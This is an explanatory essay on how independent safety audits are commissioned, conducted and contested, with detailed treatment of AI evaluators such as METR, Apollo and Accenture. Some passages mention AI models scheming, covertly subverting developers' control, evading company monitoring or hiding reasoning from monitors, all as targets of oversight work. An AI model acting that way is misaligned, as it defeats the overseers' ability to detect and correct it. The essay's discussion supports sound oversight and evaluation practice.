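# How independent audits of an organisation's safety claims are commissioned, conducted and contested

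## What an independent audit of a safety claim is

An independent audit of a safety claim is a check of whether an organisation's statement about safety is true, carried out by people who did not write the statement and do not gain from the result. Outsiders run such checks on food, household goods and company accounts. They also run them on artificial intelligence (AI), though less thoroughly so far.

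Suppose a spice importer states that its paprika contains no more than 10 milligrams of some contaminant per kilogram. This is a safety claim because it sets a limit on a risk from a particular product. The limit, 10 mg/kg, is the criterion for deciding whether the claim is true. A laboratory measures 8 mg/kg in a sample and records where the sample came from and how staff tested it. The measurement and the record together are the evidence. The laboratory is the auditor and the importer is the audited organisation. The commissioning party, which orders the test and sets its terms, may be the importer, a food regulator or a consumer group. The reader, perhaps a supermarket buyer, has only the report to rely on.

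Accountants have put the same parts into formal rules. According to *The five elements*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, a subject is suitable for an audit when somebody can measure it consistently against the criteria and gather enough evidence for a conclusion. ICAEW also requires suitable criteria, a written report and three parties, which it calls the "responsible party", the "users" and the "practitioner", or auditor.

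Without a criterion, an audit cannot test a claim. If the importer had claimed only that its paprika is "safe", the laboratory could still measure 8 mg/kg, but nobody could tell whether that figure supported the claim. Much of what AI companies publish about safety lacks such a criterion.

Even a sound audit supports a narrower conclusion than readers tend to draw. The figure of 8 mg/kg covers one contaminant in one sample, but a shopper may take it to mean that the paprika is safe to eat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, notes that financial auditors call this mismatch the "expectations gap". The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditors' mandate is more limited.

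### The maker, the buyer and the outsider

Farmers and dairy cooperatives test raw milk, the processing plant tests it again on arrival, and government regulators take random samples along the supply chain. Brundage and colleagues value this arrangement as defence in depth, but the testers have different interests. The farm wants to sell its milk. The plant has good reason to test thoroughly, since it would have to deal with a bad delivery, but it tests for its own benefit and need not publish the results. Only the regulator is a third party, because it neither buys nor sells the milk.

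In AI, the equivalents are the developer testing its own model before release, a business customer who may try the model out before paying for it, and outside bodies testing it on behalf of everyone else. The in-house testers know the system best, as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, insists in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). But they have the weakest standing to vouch for it, because they work for a company with a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders don't face that pressure, but they usually see far less because most of them get the same access as an ordinary user.

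A check by a third party is not necessarily independent. A laboratory that depends on a farm's orders for its income has a reason to please the farm, and an AI evaluator that needs a company's permission to test the next model has a similar reason to please the company.

### Evaluations, certificates, investigations and ratings

People often use "audit" for several related activities. In AI, they most often confuse an audit with an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or staged situations and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. The result is a measurement, like the 8 mg/kg. It becomes part of an audit when somebody compares it with a criterion and reports whether the claim holds. That step can be harder than the measuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood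 Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

A certificate is a formal statement that a product has met a standard. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave Fortune (2026) the example of a vacuum cleaner whose battery an independent laboratory has tested to make sure it will not catch fire. The buyer can rely on that test for years because the battery's design does not change. AI companies keep altering their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that certificates lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Accreditation is a supervising body's recognition that the laboratory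 or auditor itself is competent.

An incident investigation starts from something that has gone wrong, rather than from a claim, and investigators try to establish what happened and why. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a note on the questions such an investigation should answer after AI agents have acted against human intent, and on the access it might require. An investigation may well show that a safety claim was false, but it can proceed even if nobody made one.

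A rating ranks organisations on whatever evidence the raters can collect from outside. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

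Most of that evidence was public, including research papers, benchmark scores and the companies' own reports. The institute also sent out a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Those answers are themselves company claims, and the panel's method did not include checking them against internal records. Ten of the Index's 37 indicators concern information sharing and public messaging, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without making its models any safer. The advantage of a rating is that it covers companies that would never admit an auditor and lets readers compare them.

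### Checking a result and checking an argument

A second laboratory can check a result such as "the level is 8 mg/kg" by testing the same material again and seeing whether it gets something close to 8. Repeating the measurement is not enough to check an argument such as "our evidence shows that the risk is low". The importer might have tested five batches out of four hundred, found all five clean, and concluded that the paprika is safe. Every figure could be correct and the conclusion still wrong if the other 395 batches came from a different farm.

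The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between these when it describes how its members use outside assessors. It calls the first use confirmation, in which the assessor examines work the developer has already done. One form of confirmation is replication testing, in which the assessor reruns the developer's tests, ideally with identical prompts and scoring. The Forum says this often reveals small but important faults, such as an error in the original set-up or a model whose answers shift with minor changes in wording. The results are unlikely to match exactly, because the models' output varies from run to run.

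A methodology review looks at the design of the test. If a model scores well on questions about pathogens, for example, the reviewer asks whether that shows it could help build a weapon or only that it knows microbiology. In what the Forum calls a "holistic review", the reviewer checks the whole argument from the test results to the safety conclusion. The reviewer looks for weaknesses such as evidence that the developer left out because it undercut the conclusion, or a failure to find danger that the developer treats as proof of safety. METR did work of this kind on a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a copy of the report containing five passages that the public version lacks, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

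Someone reviewing an argument, unlike someone retesting paprika, mostly reads documents, which describe how safeguards ought to work. The Forum concedes that this gives a limited view of how the safeguards perform under stress. A thorough audit therefore needs to review the argument and retest the measurements behind it, because even a flawless argument can rest on a bad measurement.

The Forum's second function is robustness, which means testing the developer's claim with different methods that the assessor chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI describes its outside testing in these terms. For GPT-5, external teams' assessments included how long the model could work unaided and how well it could plan laboratory experiments. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than repeating the same method, because a repeat can reproduce the original mistake.

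In the third function, supplementation, the developer brings in specialists, such as biologists, to design tests that its own staff could not. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating claims. Supplementation may make the model safer, but it is not an independent audit, because the outsider is helping to produce the evidence that an auditor would later have to examine. A company that reports having "worked with external experts" could mean any of the three functions, so a reader would need to find out which.

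### What AI companies claim

Developers publish their safety claims mainly in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its properties, risks and test results, though NPR found that it can give little detail about how the testers reached those results. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. The company commits to adding safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and to judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk from the company's models is at a stated level. An auditor can replicate the test results in a system card, but has to examine the reasoning in a risk report and find out whether the company kept the commitments in its framework.

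Auditors often lack a criterion to check a safety claim against. Brundage and colleagues observe that frameworks tend to set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk, and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague. They think this is one reason outsiders have done much measuring but little verifying. The Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint and urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

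Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing for developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation against standards is included because a company could otherwise pass by claiming next to nothing, and their example of such a claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". The audit covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. They rank the confidence an audit can give on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

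This definition is demanding. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits at the lowest level. The least settled part of the definition is "relevant standards", because they describe the standards for assessing AI as nascent, and organisations differ widely on what counts as a dangerous capability. An AI auditor may have to help choose the standards before applying them, and a company that dislikes the finding can dispute that choice.

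### Who checks them

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that he estimates the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. They work mostly under voluntary agreements, although California enacted standards for "independent verification organizations" in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

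- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far models can act on their own and reviews companies' risk reports. METR lives on donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal of its own. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026.
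- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that Brundage co-founded. It works on standards for audits and, as he told Fortune, has no interest in conducting them.
- Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, alongside METR and Apollo.
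- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is an American government body, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. Both test models for companies willing to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts how CAISI found two unknown flaws in the ChatGPT Agent product and built an attack on them that worked about half the time.
- Consultancies have arrived more recently. Accenture evaluates models at Anthropic, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

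Some of these now supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. OpenAI calls its November agreements "embedded assessments", but not all of them amount to auditing. Under the plans described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will judge whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it, which is a check on a claim. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults. It will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work is closer to what the Forum calls supplementation.

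## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI chose the four organisations that will assess its models, and Anthropic chose Accenture and METR. In most industries, too, a company hires and pays its auditor, then decides the following year whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor that reports problems may therefore lose the client. The temptation to write a lenient report depends on how much the client is worth and how likely the leniency is to be discovered.

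### When a lenient report pays

An auditor who cares only about money does better with a lenient report when

added chance of rehiring × future fees > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the client's future business is worth 100,000 to the auditor, who has a 60% chance of keeping it after an honest, unfavourable report and a 90% chance after a lenient one. Leniency then brings an expected gain of 30% of 100,000, or 30,000. If the penalty for a false report is 200,000, a 15% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 30,000 as well. The auditor therefore gains financially from leniency only if the chance of detection is below 15%.

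A regulator can raise the chance of detection by having someone repeat a few of the auditor's measurements, or it can raise the penalty. It can also take the choice of auditor away from the client, so that a favourable report no longer improves the auditor's chance of being rehired. The client might then offer a bribe instead, but it would have to exceed the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a penalty of 200,000, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would raise the bribe needed to tempt the auditor from just over 10,000 to just over 40,000.

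The business at stake can be worth far more than the audit. If the auditor also sells the client 400,000 worth of consulting, and would lose that work along with the audit, leniency is worth 150,000 to the auditor and the break-even chance of detection rises to 75%. A firm known for easy audits may also attract other clients that want them.

The account so far describes an auditor who weighs up penalties. But many auditors who go easy on a client probably believe their own reports and sincerely give the client the benefit of every doubt, so changing their incentives might not change what they report. Four economists tested whether it would in India.

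### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required pollution audits since 1996. Each year a plant with high pollution potential must hire an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The board recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000,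 so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the board tried out a different arrangement on all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them into the new scheme for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on hiring their own auditors. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
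- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

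Towards the end of the second year the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants in the old scheme. The auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles (150 milligrams per cubic metre), but the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% of the back-checks did. Plants cleaning up just enough to pass would not explain this difference, because the colleges' readings would then have bunched below the limit too. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings wrongly showed a plant as within the limit.

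Under the new scheme, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias disappeared when the payments changed.

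About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). For one common measure of organic waste in water, this would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends on a few heavily polluting plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They argue against capping because those plants had a history of high pollution.

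Only the worst polluters cut their emissions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This seems to be because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading exceeded it by less than half.

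A second experiment, run alongside the first, supports that reading. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for the study's funder, describes doubling government inspections from two to four a year at a random half of plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from the threat of a sanction.

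Every plant in the new scheme got the whole package, so the comparison cannot show which part caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test each part separately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the other parts. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling through the first year. The researchers take this as evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. But nobody randomised its timing, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010 could also explain the jump.

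The parts of the scheme also probably depend on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Back-checks alone are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because plants will still want to rehire lenient ones. And a randomly assigned auditor may still invent results if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling. So a reformer who copies only one feature of the scheme, such as the central pool, should not expect an 80% drop in false reports.

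Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the scheme at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as back-checkers starting to collude with the auditors.

### Factory inspections and company accounts

Western brands often pay inspectors to check their suppliers' factories for illegal or dangerous conditions. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

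These are patterns in existing records, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat results. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a returning inspector may find fewer problems because the factory fixed those found on the first visit. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat finding, in a different industry and across many countries. The result on training suggests that removing conflicts of interest is not enough, because a poorly trained inspector can miss a blocked fire exit even with no financial reason to overlook it.

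The finding about repeat visits poses a problem for AI audits, because an embedded evaluator needs months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, and gets to know the staff well in that time. Duflo and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

In company accounts, critics have long worried about opinion shopping, in which a company changes auditors to get a more favourable report. Early studies found that companies often switched after a bad opinion but tended to get another bad one from the new firm, which made shopping look ineffective. Clive Lennox's *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) argued that a company's report should be compared with the one it would have received had it made the opposite decision about switching,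 since a company in trouble may get a bad report from any auditor. Using a statistical model, Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often had they made the opposite decision. The result depends on the model, because the reports they would have received can't be observed. It does suggest that companies can shop for opinions by keeping a lenient auditor as well as by dropping a strict one.

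Credit ratings provide some evidence that the amount of business at stake matters. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose, as the inequality would predict. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. That makes it harder for a company to withhold the fee for a poor rating, but the company can still take its next bond to another agency.

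### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic has gone further than any other AI company in paying for its own evaluation. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and six days later the company announced the first of them. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

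Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic's reason for paying in the meantime was that neither source exists yet.

Accenture has more at stake than the evaluation fee. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025 to put Claude into large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture also sells a security product built on Claude. Accenture expected its work with AI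 partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year. A damning report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its own clients. The consulting example from the inequality applies here, but Accenture also has sales to third parties at stake. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

A whitewash could hurt Accenture, a large firm with many other clients, because missing a danger at Anthropic would be a very public failure. The contract is also non-exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators who might contradict Accenture. Duflo and colleagues accept that big firms with reputations to protect have more reason to be honest but, citing recent American history, argue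 that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reports their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

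Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. Anthropic's own test, published a month later, is easier to pass. It asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may not be dependent. But an evaluator can want to keep a client without depending on it, so the researchers' condition is better.

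The letter's conditions rule out a fee that depends on the findings, but they would allow a flat fee from a company that is free to hire somebody else next time. That company can still reward a lenient report by rehiring the auditor, without putting anything in the contract.

### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR avoids fees. Its donors are mostly foundations and individuals, along with the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without paying for the computing. It doesn't seem short of money, having raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

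Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI, the institute that works on audit standards, had raised $7.5 million, mostly from philanthropic backers, and that its donors also included current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented these employees as insiders who wanted more accountability. METR's rule would exclude donations from the current employees. Since AVERI does not plan to conduct audits, these donations pose a less direct risk than they would at METR, though a standard-setter can also be lenient towards an industry.

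An auditor that refuses fees can still depend on the company it audits for access. METR needs to see unreleased models, and only the company that built a model can provide that access. METR disclosed in one report that this work, along with the free computing it receives, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. An accountant who loses a client can look for another, but if Anthropic denies METR access, METR can't get access to Anthropic's unreleased models from anyone else.

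After Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked its independence, saying it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

The reply covers direct payments, but the objection about investors concerns indirect funding. In the longest version of the objection, Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares. Their value, he said, helps to fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz said that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the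 shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others".

Even if Bass were right about the money, it would make METR's reports lenient only if a donor cared about the value of the shares, noticed an unfavourable report and cut the funding, and if METR feared the loss despite having many other donors. The funding could also encourage alarming findings. Infobae links several of METR's backers to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the dangers of AI, and people who give because they fear a catastrophe may be more receptive to such findings. METR could weaken both suspicions by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether that donor holds shares in an AI company.

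The objection about staff has firmer support because METR has conceded part of it. It disclosed that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of the companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who has lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

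Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to keep in a profession with many thousands of qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that evaluators with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies' staff. That is a fair reason to hire former OpenAI researchers, but a much weaker reason to let somebody assess a partner's or housemate's work. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. Outsiders would find it easier to trust a flat ban on assessors with close personal ties to the people whose work they assess, if METR could still staff its projects.

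SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems to me the most serious of the criticisms, because it would apply equally to an evaluator with no financial conflicts of interest and no friends in the industry.

### Tests by a rival

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results that August. Each company ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the external safeguards switched off. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

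A competitor has the expertise to conduct an audit and can pay for it itself. It also has little reason to flatter, so the concern is that it will be unfair rather than too lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI each published some unflattering findings about the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. But Anthropic also judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. That finding is easier to believe than praise from a paid consultant because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from it.

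When two companies test each other, each knows a harsh report may provoke one in return, and both would suffer if the public concluded that all such models were dangerous. Neither company is likely to show a competitor its training methods or unreleased models, so this kind of test suits finished products better than internal practices. Participation was also voluntary, so a developer that expected to do badly could decline.

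### Taking the choice away from the company

Anthropic itself favours pooled funding as the remedy. Developers, or taxpayers, would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Anthropic proposed this in a policy framework in June 2026, The Tribune reports. Gujarat's central pool worked this way, although the researchers raised the money themselves instead of charging the plants.

A pool would stop a company from withholding the fee after a bad report. But if the company still chose the evaluator, it could direct the pool's money to the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues point out that in their own scheme, fixed pay from a central pool without random assignment would leave plants with a reason to shop for favourable auditors. Anthropic's proposal therefore also needs someone other than Anthropic to choose the evaluator.

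The reverse arrangement, in which the company pays the evaluator but does not choose it, would probably do more good. A regulator or an industry body could choose the evaluator, set the fee and bill the company. The company's money would do little harm because neither the fee nor the evaluator's next contract would depend on what the company thought of the report. This would also be easier to set up than a pool, since developers would not have to create a common fund or agree on each one's share.

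OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let the company choose its evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team as well as setting the terms. Some vetting is reasonable when outsiders will handle secret models. But a company that can veto individuals can also exclude the people most likely to criticise it, so it would be safer to limit the veto to security concerns and have the evaluator publish each refusal.

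The contracts are also short. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, and the scope of a second METR project has not yet been agreed. OpenAI will therefore know how the first round went before the larger projects begin, and an evaluator can notice this without anyone making a threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

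According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A possible takeover is a much larger reward than any evaluation fee, and the open letter's ban on ownership by AI companies would apply only after a sale.

Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult in AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, all certified to do the same job. The few dozen organisations that evaluate AI have different specialities, so a random draw could send SecureBio's biologists to test for deceptive behaviour, which is outside their field. For some subjects there may be only two or three credible candidates. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

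A fixed term would be a more practical start. If a company had to keep its evaluator for three years and could not dismiss it early except for misconduct, the evaluator could issue an unfavourable report in the first year without losing the contract, although the company might later decline to renew it. A rule against immediate renewal would remove that concern, but the next evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

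Back-checks would also help, and they do not require many evaluators. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, with the same models and the same access. At present, different bodies sometimes test the same model, so a badly wrong result may be discovered by chance. Evaluators would have a stronger reason to get every test right if they knew that another team would repeat one in five.

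## What the auditor may see and may publish

An evaluator will find little if its contract limits it to one model and a few weeks, even if the company cannot dismiss it, and the public will learn even less if the company can edit the report. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), outside evaluators of AI often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so each company agrees the terms of access with each evaluator by contract.

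Outsiders rarely see these contracts and know their terms mostly from what the two sides choose to disclose. The excerpts OpenAI published from its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) list the terms of the agreement among the things an evaluator must keep secret.

### The question and the period

The first phase of METR's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, and will set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a much broader survey in October, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", as thezvi reports. The largest run is a sensible place to start,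 but if METR finds nothing alarming there, many readers will probably take that as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general, even though this phase won't detect problems in other runs.

Apollo's agreement centres on four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence could refute any of these, and a single attempt inside the company would refute the third. Apollo therefore has a criterion for testing the claims, which many AI safety claims lack.

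A fixed list may leave out something serious that an evaluator comes across. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to be free to change the scope during the work, because important problems may emerge only then. And thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety policies, which is central to an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

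The dates of an assessment also limit what the auditor may see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, so a stronger model finished on 17 March would have fallen outside the assessment. A company that knows the dates could hold a model back until the window closes. But an advantage of fixed dates is that they need not depend on launches. Outside tests often take place just before a launch, when the company is in a hurry, whereas METR designed this assessment to recur at intervals regardless of launches.

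### Systems, documents and staff

Evaluators usually access a model through an API, which lets outside software send it requests and receive its answers. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire as well.

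This access let METR measure what the model could do, but it was less useful for judging whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from them because they suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. But a later model that seemed to misbehave less might have improved or might have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR warned that an evaluator cannot tell which by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out. With API access alone, the evaluator could reach the same favourable finding in either case.

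Anthropic has given evaluators more access. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (the model's design). Excluding architecture could affect a finding because a new design might, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where no monitor could read it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share them, after internal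 approval, when the stakes justify it.

OpenAI restricts whom its evaluators can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo, an evaluator, may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee could hardly use Apollo to report a problem discreetly. The evaluators also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Even if everyone on the approved list is honest, they may not know about a problem, and this can distort a finding. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that embedded evaluation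 has no agreed standards yet.

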